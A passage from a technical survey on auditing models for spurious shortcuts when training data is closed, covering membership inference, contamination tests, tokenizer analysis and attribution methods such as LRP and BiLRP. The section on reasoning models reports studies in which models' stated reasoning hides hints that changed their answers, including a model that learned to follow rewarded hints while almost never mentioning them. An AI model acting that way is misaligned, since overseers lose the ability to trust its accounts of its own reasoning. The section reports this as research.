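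Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made an almost ideal comparison in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for the smallest OLMo 2 model, in the original order, but replaced a small part of the data with documents of their own. To choose these, they sorted candidate documents into 7,814 pairs of similar source, length and difficulty, and included one from each pair by coin flip. They compared the resulting model with the one from the institute's published run, which used identical training data except for the replacements.

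The main results come from 4,832 of these pairs, in which one document was entirely new to the model and was used in training once. In 85.4% of the pairs, that document gained more probability than its partner. Training on a document once therefore has a real effect on average, but the effect varies so much between documents that it rarely shows whether a particular document was in the training data. With the exact comparison model, the likelihood-ratio test had an AUC of 0.767 and flagged only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. At that rate, if 0.2% of candidates were members, more than 99 of every 100 flagged documents would be false alarms.

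The test did better in some conditions. For short Stack Exchange posts, it detected 52% of members once the researchers set a separate threshold for that source. For arXiv papers, it detected 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, although each of these two figures comes from only about 100 pairs. A single document is therefore hard to detect unless it was repeated or is a type of text on which the test works unusually well.

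### The missing null distribution

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the model's training data, so they could measure false positives directly. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can do this for a commercial model. The false-positive rate is the probability that the test flags a document when the model was not trained on it. To measure it, a tester would have to retrain the model many times without that document and record the document's score each time. These scores form the test's null distribution. This is impossible if the rest of the corpus is secret, and retraining would be far too expensive even if the corpus were public.

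Testers use substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues criticise each of them. Documents published after the model's training cutoff, as in WikiMIA, differ in date and topic from those published before it. Documents from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the developer may have collected that source years earlier, so that neither set was in the corpus. Authors can also compare a published text with their own unpublished drafts, but publishing a text changes what appears elsewhere on the internet.

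Their example of this last problem is Harry Potter. Suppose that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A model that was not trained on any of the books would still assign the real text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because it was trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. The test would then wrongly indicate that the books were in the corpus.

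Most of the text that Banaei and colleagues inserted into the corpus came from arXiv, but arXiv papers they had *not* inserted also became more probable, by 0.0421 in log-probability per token. Inserting a paper raised its own log-probability by a further 0.0232 per token. A tester without comparable arXiv papers from outside the corpus could easily mistake the general gain for arXiv papers for the gain from including a particular paper.

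Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of evidence, such as a random string that a publisher adds to an article before releasing it. The publisher can later check how the model ranks that string among all the others that could have been drawn. If the model was not trained on the string, every rank is equally likely, so the probability that it lands in the top 10 of 1,000 is at most 1%. The test is sound, but someone has to plant the string before the developer collects the data, and most audits start too late for that.

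### Testing a whole collection

A tester can combine weak evidence about single documents into stronger evidence about a collection. *Dataset inference* tests whether a model was trained on a whole collection, such as a publisher's archive. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposes that a trusted third party, such as a law-enforcement agency, could obtain the model's probabilities and settle a dispute between an author and a developer. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) conclude that membership inference works on language models only when the tester presents several documents together.

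With their exact comparison model, Banaei and colleagues needed to pool results from 13 matched pairs to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. They needed 14 pairs with a model retrained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the published version from before the final stage of pretraining, which was the only comparison model an outsider could simply download.

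Those numbers depend on every document having a similar partner known to be outside the corpus. Without such partners, adding documents doesn't solve the problem, because a general shift towards arXiv papers affects all arXiv papers and does not average out. Zhang and colleagues also direct their Harry Potter example at dataset inference, so their objection applies to large collections too.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the access that the test needs. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a method that uses only generated text but fails if the developer trained on less than half of the collection. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) also needs no probabilities. The tester fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the collection and observes how much its outputs on the rest change. They change more if the collection was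 in the original training data. This method requires permission to fine-tune, which is itself substantial access.

For an audit, dataset inference is more useful than a test of single documents. For example, if a published data summary names a dataset but not its version, an auditor could test the known versions, but would still need suitable outside documents for each.

### Leaked benchmarks

A model trained on a benchmark's questions and answers can score well without being able to do the task. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) introduces a test for such training that needs no comparison model. The order in which a benchmark's examples are published is usually arbitrary, so a model that was never trained on the benchmark should assign about the same probability to that order as to any other. A model trained on the published file may have memorised part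 of the sequence, and would then assign the published order a higher probability.

The tester compares the probability the model assigns to the published order of the examples with the probabilities it assigns to many random orders. Without a leak, the published order has a one in 1,000 chance of being more probable than all of 999 random orders. The shuffles provide the null distribution that membership inference lacks, and the tester can generate as many as needed.

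The method reliably detected leaks in models as small as 1.4 billion weights, with benchmarks of only 1,000 examples that appeared a few times in the corpus. An audit of four popular models found little evidence of widespread leaks. However, *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of language models across many languages, used the test on other models and reports leaks of four multilingual benchmarks in the 7-billion-weight chat versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral, at a significance level of 0.001.

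A positive result is strong evidence of a leak if the order of the examples is arbitrary. If the creators had sorted them by topic, the model might assign the published order a higher probability even without a leak. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the test would miss a leak if the developer had shuffled the examples before training. Still, this is one of the few checks that can partly make up for developers not disclosing overlap between their training data and their tests.

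### Shares of languages and code

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens rather than single letters. Developers often publish the tokenizer even when the model is closed, so that customers can estimate what a query will cost. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Mixture Inference* that the tokenizer reveals a lot about the data its developer built it from.

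Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The developer starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a body of text, and merges it into a new token. The developer then recounts the pairs and merges again until the vocabulary is large enough. The tokenizer stores the merges in order, so the list shows which pair was most frequent at each step.

Suppose that in a fixed amount of English the pair "t" and "h" occurs 200 times and the pair of a semicolon and a line break never occurs. In the same amount of code, the counts are 50 and 150. If the developer's procedure merged the semicolon pair first, that pair must have been at least as frequent in the mixture. With a share c of code, this means:

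150c ≥ 200(1 − c) + 50c, and therefore c ≥ 2/3

A single merge has shown that at least two thirds of this imaginary corpus was code. Hayase and colleagues set up such an inequality for each merge and each pair that it beat. For shares α₁ to αₙ, and counts c in sample text of each kind after the earlier merges, the pair m merged at step t must satisfy:

Σ αᵢ cᵢ,ₘ ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ,ₚ for every other pair p

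Because the samples differ somewhat from the real data, there may be no set of shares that satisfies every inequality. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the shares that violate the inequalities least.

The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they trained themselves. For mixtures of ten languages, the typical error was roughly 0.015 percentage points. The error rose to nearly 2 points when they trained the tokenizers on web pages but took their samples from Wikipedia, which is still accurate enough for a broad picture.

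They then estimated the makeup of the data used to train commercial tokenizers. By their estimates, code made up about 63% of the data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and about 58% for an early Claude tokenizer. Languages other than English made up 39% of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer, compared with 3% for GPT-3.5's.

These shares describe the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for its first LLaMA model, but the estimate from the tokenizer was 23%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mixture. Developers also reuse tokenizers. Llama 3's tokenizer contains all 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's, so only the 27,744 merges that Meta added reflect Meta's data.

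An auditor can use the estimates to choose where to look. A language with a tiny share is a sensible place to test for crude rules, since the model had few examples to learn better ones from. But the shares do not show which features occur together within a language, so they cannot reveal a spurious correlation.

### Text that a model can reproduce

Sometimes a model has memorised long passages of a text and can generate them word for word. Zhang and colleagues accept this as sound evidence that the model was trained on the text, because a model is extremely unlikely to produce a long and distinctive passage by chance.

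Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorisation of 200 books in 14 models. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. It had memorised some books entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel, which it could reproduce almost verbatim.

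A text may be in the training data even if an auditor can't extract it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their test rated most likely to be in one model's training data. Of these, 713 were in it, but the researchers could not extract any of them with a meaningful probability. Extraction therefore recovers an unrepresentative part of the corpus, so an auditor can't estimate how common a feature is in the corpus by counting it in the recovered passages.

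### Tracing an output to training examples

*Training-data attribution* starts from an output and looks for the training examples behind it. One approach uses influence functions, which estimate how an output would change if training had given one example slightly more weight. For a training example z and a test example y, the estimated change in the loss on y is proportional to:

−∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

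The two gradients, ∇L(y) and ∇L(z), describe how the loss on each example changes as the weights change. H describes the curvature of the total training loss, so its inverse accounts for how easily the weights can move in each direction. A negative result means emphasizing z more in training would have lowered the loss on y. H has one row and one column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it for large models.

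Influence functions are more useful than membership inference for a shortcut audit because they connect the training data to particular predictions. If the most influential examples for a "waterbird" prediction all showed lakes but had little else in common, the auditor would have good reason to suspect that the model relies on the background. But the auditor has to supply every candidate training example z. The formula also gives a number for a text that was never in the corpus, so it can't show that the text was there. Estimating the Hessian H properly also requires a sample of the training data.

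OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches an OLMo model's training data for passages that match parts of the model's answer word for word. This requires an index of the entire corpus. Shi and colleagues used a similar index, infini-gram, to check that the texts they had chosen as non-members shared few 13-token sequences with OLMo 2's training data. A match shows that the words were in the data, but the model might have produced them without that passage.

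### Open corpora as stand-ins

An auditor without the corpus can search a public one that probably resembles it. Many developers draw on Common Crawl, Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv, so their corpora overlap. The auditor might count how often each occupation appears with each pronoun in OLMo 2's data, and then test the closed model for the strongest associations. This suggests possible shortcuts that the auditor might not have thought of, without requiring the developer to reveal its data.

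A public stand-in corpus is most reliable for finding world-induced correlations, which any large collection of text or images is likely to contain. It may lack the closed corpus's sampling-induced correlations, so an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in it could wrongly clear the closed model.

Stand-ins have already worked poorly in membership inference, where Duan and colleagues tried several public models as reference models for Pythia and found that most performed badly and that combining them did not help. Some findings do carry over between corpora. Shi and colleagues' main results on OLMo 2 also held for OLMo 3 and for two model families from other developers. But those results concern testing methods and give little assurance that a particular spurious correlation will carry over too.

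### Presence in the data and reliance by the model

Even a perfect membership test would not show which shortcuts a model relies on, which is the main question of a shortcut audit. Suppose an auditor could prove that a closed fake-news detector was trained on ISOT, the corpus whose spurious correlations Verma counted. The detector might rely on the name "Reuters", the agency's general style, or both, and its developer might have deleted the name before training.

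The imprecision of membership tests matters less in an audit for shortcuts than in a copyright dispute. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) showed that these tests often flag examples that were not in the training data but closely resemble ones that were. It concludes that the tests can identify groups of similar examples that a model has memorised, but not which members of a group were in its training data. A shortcut comes from a pattern across many examples, so evidence that the corpus contained many texts of a certain kind may be enough to raise a suspicion, though it shows only that the model had the opportunity to learn the shortcut.

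An auditor who knows what a model was trained on may still not know how heavily it relies on a shortcut. In the Waterbirds experiment, Sagawa and colleagues' standard network relied on the background much more heavily after one pass over the training images than after 300. The images were the same, so a perfect membership test would give identical results for both versions of the network. An auditor could discover the difference only by examining the network's predictions or its internal features.

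## Explaining single predictions and grouping the explanations

The simplest way to examine a prediction is to remove part of the input and see whether the output changes. An auditor who has the weights can instead trace the output back through the network. Both methods explain one prediction at a time, so an auditor looking for shortcuts also needs a way to group thousands of explanations.

### Occlusion

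Occlusion requires only the model's outputs. The auditor covers one patch of an image, runs the altered image through the model, and records how far the score for the original label falls:

importance of patch p = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

Repeating this for every patch produces an attribution map. A 224-by-224-pixel image split into 16-by-16-pixel patches takes 197 queries, one for the original image and one for each of the 196 patches. With text, the auditor deletes words or sentences.

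Removing a patch from an image means putting something in its place, and a grey square can lower the model's score simply because no training image contained one. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced each region with a blurred copy, which keeps the image closer to an ordinary photograph.

Occlusion can also miss redundant cues. If a photographer's signature appears in two corners, covering only one may not change the prediction, and testing every pair of patches would take more than 19,000 queries. In an extreme case, Verma's fake-news classifiers relied on overall writing style, so deleting one word at a time would probably reveal little.

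If the auditor already suspects a feature, repeated queries come with a guarantee. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, analysed a test that changes the feature at random n times and reports a dependency if the output ever moves by more than ε. The test never flags a feature that has no effect. It detects an effect larger than ε with a probability of at least

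1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is the largest change the test makes to the feature, and L limits how fast the output can change with the input. With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, five queries give a detection probability of 92%. For ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that the test needs roughly 20,000 queries, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features.

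### The reasons a language model gives

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can read it without access to the weights. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often this reasoning leaves out a cue that changed the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. If adding the hint switched a model's answer to the suggested one, the model had very probably used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

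Their other experiment is closer to a shortcut audit because the model learned to use the cue in training. They trained a model in environments that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

Later work found written reasoning more informative, at least for complicated cues. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, the evaluation organisation METR (2025) used hints that a model could hardly exploit without working through them in writing, and found that the reasoning almost always revealed them. Shortcuts tend to be simple rules that a model can apply without such working, so this result offers little reassurance to someone looking for them. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates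 may not apply to current ones.

A suspicious cue mentioned in the model's stated reasoning gives the auditor a good lead to test, but a cue may have determined the answer even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. Adding or removing the cue and comparing the answers provides better evidence than reading the reasoning, and requires no more access to the model.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

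With the weights, an auditor can compute a whole attribution map from one pass forward through the network and one pass back. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works this way. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, used it to look for shortcuts. LRP divides the model's output f(x) into one relevance score for each input p, so that the scores add up to the output:

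Σ Rₚ = f(x)

The calculation starts from the output and moves down one layer at a time. Each unit j passes its relevance to the units i below it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

In the simplest version, the contribution zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i multiplied by the weight between i and j.

Suppose that a tiny network scores photographs for "waterbird" from two inputs, the strength of a duck-like bill and the amount of water in the background. In one photograph, the bill has the value 1 and the water has the value 2. The network has two hidden units, which output zero if their sum is negative:

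h₁ = max(0, 3 × bill − 1 × water) = max(0, 3 − 2) = 1

h₂ = max(0, 1 × bill + 2 × water) = max(0, 1 + 4) = 5

score = 1 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ = 1 + 10 = 11

The output therefore passes a relevance of 1 to h₁ and 10 to h₂, which pass it on to the inputs:

| Hidden unit | Relevance | Passed to bill | Passed to water |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 3/1 × 1 = 3 | −2/1 × 1 = −2 |
| h₂ | 10 | 1/5 × 10 = 2 | 4/5 × 10 = 8 |
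| Total | 11 | 5 | 6 |

LRP attributes slightly more of the score to the water than to the bill, which would make an auditor suspicious.

Occlusion gives the same value for the water but a smaller one for the bill. Setting the water to 0 lowers the score from 11 to 5, a drop of 6. Setting the bill to 0 lowers the score only to 8, a drop of 3 instead of 5, because h₁ cannot fall below zero.

The result also depends on the version of LRP. A common variant, LRP-γ, emphasizes positive contributions by replacing each weight w with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is w if it is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 1, it assigns 3.5 to the bill and 7.5 to the water for the same network and photograph, so the water now looks about twice as important as the bill.

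### Sorting heatmaps with SpRAy

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) so that a person could inspect a few groups of heatmaps instead of thousands of images. SpRAy computes an LRP heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size, and groups them by spectral clustering. This method links similar heatmaps and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. It also produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump from one to the next indicates that the groups are well separated.

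SpRAy sorts heatmaps rather than photographs, so it can separate images that look alike and receive the same label when the model used different cues for them.

The researchers tried this on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One of their models was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model than a deep neural network. Using SpRAy, they found four strategies behind its "horse" predictions. One group of heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and another the wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The other two groups highlighted a source tag, a line of text naming where the picture came from, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape ones.

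About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and people had used the benchmark for years without noticing. The classifier's horse score fell considerably when the researchers cut the tag out of horse photographs, and its prediction changed from "car" to "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari. These tests are much stronger evidence of the shortcut than the heatmaps are.

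A deep network that the researchers had fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC photographs focused on the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely affected it. However, SpRAy revealed that this network used a different shortcut to recognise aeroplanes. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers' software padded the edges of the photographs, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network used this padding to recognise the class, and changing it strongly affected the output. The researchers had missed the shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Searching the original photographs would not have revealed it either, because the software added the padding during preprocessing.

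SpRAy has two limits that matter when the training data are closed. First, it grouped the source tags separately for portrait and landscape pictures, presumably because resizing the heatmaps to the same shape put the tags in different places. A cue that appears in a different place in each image might not form a group. Second, the auditor has to supply the images. Lapuschkin and colleagues had the benchmark's own photographs, some of which carried the tag. An auditor who collected new pictures of horses without tags would have no heatmap that highlighted one, and the classifier would appear sound.

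### Explaining similarity with BiLRP

LRP explains the score for a label, but many foundation models have no labels until someone builds a downstream model on them. They turn each input into a *representation*, a list of h numbers φ₁ to φₕ, and a downstream classifier works from that list. If two X-rays have similar representations, the classifier will tend to treat them alike. A common measure of the similarity is the dot product:

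s(x, x′) = φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + … + φₕ(x)φₕ(x′)

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced BiLRP to explain this number. It divides the similarity among *pairs* of features, one from each input:

BiLRP(x, x′) = Σₘ LRP(φₘ, x) ⊗ LRP(φₘ, x′)

For each number φₘ in the representation, the auditor runs LRP once on each input, then multiplies every score for one input by every score for the other (written ⊗). The explanation is the sum of these products over all h numbers.

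The tiny bird network can serve as an example if its two hidden units are taken as the representation. Two photographs that both have a bill of 1 and water of 2 have the representation (1, 5), so their similarity is 1 × 1 + 5 × 5 = 26. LRP splits h₁ into 3 for the bill and −2 for the water, and h₂ into 1 and 4. The pairs then receive these scores:

- bill with bill: 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10
- bill with water, counted in both directions: 2 × (3 × (−2) + 1 × 4) = −4
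- water with water: (−2) × (−2) + 4 × 4 = 20

They add up to 26. The network represents the two photographs as similar mainly because both show water. An auditor can find this out without a label or a downstream task.

Eberle and colleagues proved that the scores add up to the similarity in networks of this type if the units have no biases, which are constants added to their sums. Two images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, so users of the method combine pixels into patches and display only the strongest connections. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) extends BiLRP to text, with propagation rules suited to transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, describes the underlying LRP calculation as essentially a linear approximation around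 a reference input. BiLRP's scores may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a large change in the input.

### Text on X-rays

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used BiLRP to examine PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. To simulate the early pandemic, when scans of COVID-19 patients were scarce, they combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), none of which showed COVID-19, with 535 scans from a GitHub collection, 342 of which showed the disease. They then trained a simple classifier to detect COVID-19 from PubMedCLIP's representations of these scans.

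The classifier reached an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over scans with and without COVID-19. On the GitHub scans alone it was only about 75%. The false-positive rates account for most of the difference:

| Test scans without COVID-19 | Number | False positives | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| NIH | 45 | 0 | 0% |
| Both together | 70 | 10 | 14% |

The same 10 errors give a false-positive rate of 40% on the GitHub scans but only 14% on all scans without the disease, because the total includes 45 easy NIH scans. With a larger share of NIH scans, the fault would have been even harder to see. Only 168 of the 2,720 negative examples in the training set were GitHub scans, and a test set with that mix would have had a false-positive rate of about 2.5%.

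Splitting the results this way requires a record of each scan's source, but BiLRP did not need one. For pairs of COVID-19 scans, it traced the similarity to text annotations that appeared on both images rather than to the lungs. It also did not need the COVID-19 classifier, so an auditor could have run it before anyone trained one.

LRP heatmaps then showed why the classifier produced false positives. It used annotations as evidence both for and against COVID-19, and the evidence against was usually in the upper right corner. The NIH scans, which made up most of the negative training examples, had consistent annotations. Negative scans from GitHub had different ones, so the classifier often labelled them positive.

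The researchers illustrate this with selected pairs and do not say how often text dominates the similarity across the dataset. They also knew the source of every scan. The experiment therefore shows that BiLRP can reveal such a fault, but not how reliably an auditor without that knowledge would find it.

BIFOLD, the researchers' own institute, explains in *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP, the general image model it builds on. Other models built on CLIP could inherit it too.

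### Logos on trucks and people with fish

To find out whether the problem extended beyond medicine, Kauffmann and colleagues examined CLIP itself and two other foundation models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins. They compared these with a supervised network, which learned from labelled images. They trained two classifiers on top of each model, one for eight types of truck and one for 16 types of fish, using photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection.

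BiLRP showed that CLIP represented two images of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins relied on the truck. In images of fish, all three models responded mainly to the people holding the fish. CLIP relied on their faces, and the other two on their bodies.

The researchers then tested these suspicions. They inserted a similar logo into all 400 test images of trucks. For the fish, they separated images with and without people, and reweighted the images with people so that a person's presence no longer helped to identify the fish. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

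| Model | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

In the logo test, CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points, or 18 images, while the other models lost less than one point. Of CLIP's 78 errors on the images with the logo, 55.1% were other types of truck that it labelled "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% of the other models' errors. The researchers changed only the logo, so it must have caused the difference.

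The fish test is harder to interpret because it compares different photographs instead of altered versions of the same ones. Accuracy also fell on fish without people, even for the supervised network, and only BarlowTwins did clearly worse with people than without. The pattern of errors is better evidence. When SimCLR and BarlowTwins misclassified fish in photographs with people, more than 70% of their wrong answers were among the six types of fish that people most often hold in ImageNet, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network.

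### Removing the response to text

Kauffmann and colleagues also tried to repair CLIP without correcting each downstream classifier separately. From an early layer, they removed the feature maps (grids of values that record where in the image a pattern occurs) that responded most strongly to text.

Without the repair, accuracy on trucks was 85.0% on the original images and 80.5% with the added logo. Removing one feature map raised accuracy with the logo to 83.8%. Removing five raised it to 85.0%, close to the 85.2% on the original images. Removing 20 eliminated the logo's effect, but accuracy fell to 81.2% on both sets. Someone who repairs a model this way therefore needs a test that shows when to stop, and the researchers had to know about the logo to build that test.

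They did not report a similar repair for PubMedCLIP, so it is unclear whether the method would have reduced the false positives on X-rays. The method would also impair any downstream application that depends on reading text in images.

### The training method and the corpus

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts come less from the data than from the training method. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and text or a famous face in an image often helps. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to recognise that two crops of a picture belong together. A person in the middle is likely to appear in both crops, so the model can solve the task without learning much about the fish. The journal version, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), also names the learning method's built-in biases as a primary source of the shortcuts.

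The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. CLIP was trained on captioned images from the internet and the other models were not, so CLIP differs from them in both data and training method. Training models with several methods on the same images would separate the effects of data and method.

If the conclusion is right, an auditor can infer little about a closed corpus from a shortcut in the model. CLIP's strong response to text doesn't mean that logos accompanied garbage trucks in its training data, or even that the data contained unusually many logos. The downstream classifier learned the harmful correlation from ImageNet. An explanation that shows no shortcut doesn't prove that the data are free of such correlations either, since SimCLR and BarlowTwins largely ignored the logos that CLIP relied on.

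This is less of a problem for the developers of downstream models. Once BiLRP has shown that the foundation model responds strongly to text, they can count how often text accompanies each label in their own fine-tuning data.

### Do heatmaps depend on the model?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether attribution maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the maps before and after. In another test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of one trained on the true labels. If a map hardly changes, it can't explain what the model learned from the data.

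Plain gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each pixel, passed both tests, as did GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without using a trained model. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges a heatmap by whether it looks sensible.

Adebayo and colleagues tested "gradient times input", which multiplies each gradient by the value of the input, but did not test LRP directly. The maps from gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of weights were randomised, although the signs of the scores changed. In the tiny bird network, this method gives 5 × 1 = 5 for the bill and 3 × 2 = 6 for the water, the same scores as basic LRP, because the two methods are equivalent in networks of this type without biases. *A Simple Saliency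 Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that LRP maps also still showed a bird after several blocks were randomised.

Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop LRP, reply that a good method can do badly on the weight test. Two maps of noise have almost no similarity, so a noisy method gets an excellent score without explaining anything. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, and a faithful map should not highlight the lake before or after randomisation. In their own occlusion tests, LRP and even Guided Backpropagation predicted the effect of covering parts of the image better than plain gradients did.

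The reply is a persuasive argument against ranking methods by the weight test alone, but it isn't a reason to trust a heatmap just because it looks plausible. Occlusion tests come closer to measuring what an auditor needs to know, but a good average score doesn't guarantee that a particular heatmap is right. It is safer to change the highlighted part of the input, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag.

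### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection to methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including the popular SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

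For example, suppose two models each take one input, the brightness of a source tag, from 0 to 1. The baseline is 0, and the tag in a certain photograph has a brightness of 1. Model A's output rises from 0 to 1 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 1. Model B's output stays at 0 until the brightness reaches 0.5, and then rises to 1 at full brightness. Any complete method gives the tag a score of 1 − 0 = 1 in both models, but a slight dimming of the tag changes only model B's output.

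The theorem generalises this to any two ways in which a model might respond to small changes in a feature. If the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks of reasonable size are, there are models that respond in these two ways and have identical scores. A test based only on the scores therefore satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rate at which the test detects a dependency that exists, and specificity is the rate at which it correctly rules out a feature that has no effect. Both are measured for the model on which the test performs worst. In that case, the scores are no better than random guessing.

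To test whether real networks are easier to explain than the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked whether the scores identified features that the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

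These results are less damaging to a shortcut audit than they may seem. The theorem is about small changes, but an auditor usually wants to know what happens when a tag is removed. In the one-input example, removing the tag lowers the output by 1 in both models, as the score indicates. The image experiments also treated single pixels as features, whereas a source tag covers many. The theorem is stated for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, not LRP, although LRP scores also add up to the output.

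The objection still holds when features interact. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two tags is present. If a picture contains both tags, a method that treats them equally gives each a score of 0.5, but removing only one doesn't change the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, which an auditor can do without the weights.

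### Where, but not what

Even an accurate heatmap shows only which parts of an image influenced a prediction. Kauffmann and colleagues met this problem when they examined D2Neighbors, a program that detects manufacturing defects by comparing the pixels of a product photograph with those of flawless examples. It raises an alarm if the difference is large. The program did well on five types of product, with an average F1 score of 0.92. The heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, but also parts of the background, for no obvious reason.

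The researchers then described each image as a sum of coarse and fine patterns and calculated how much each pattern contributed to the alarm. The background contributions came mostly from very fine detail, such as image noise. To test the effect of this detail, they switched to better image-shrinking software, which smooths it out. The share of defects that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%, and the F1 score fell to 0.80, even though the images had improved. Blurring all images before training brought the F1 score back to 0.93.

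The original heatmaps would not have suggested this test, because noise was spread over the background and had no shape that a person could recognise. Similarly, a heatmap of an X-ray can highlight an annotation without showing whether the model responds to particular letters, to any text, or just to bright marks on a dark background.

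## Searching the model's internal features

Heatmaps can reveal a shortcut, such as reliance on the source tag in horse photographs, only in images that contain the cue. An auditor with the weights can also search the network for *internal features*, which are units or directions that respond to a recognisable pattern. If a unit responds to source tags and raises the score for "horse", the auditor can sometimes discover this without a tagged picture of a horse.

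### Neurons that respond to words and pictures

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described single neurons in CLIP that respond to the same idea in pictures and in writing. The "Spider-Man" neuron, for example, responds to images of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character.

To interpret a neuron, the researchers ran a large image collection through CLIP and looked at the pictures that activated it most. They also used feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to raise the neuron's activation. Feature visualisation doesn't require an existing picture of what the neuron responds to, so it can reveal a response that none of the auditor's test images would trigger. However, the resulting images often look unlike anything in the training data and can be hard to interpret.

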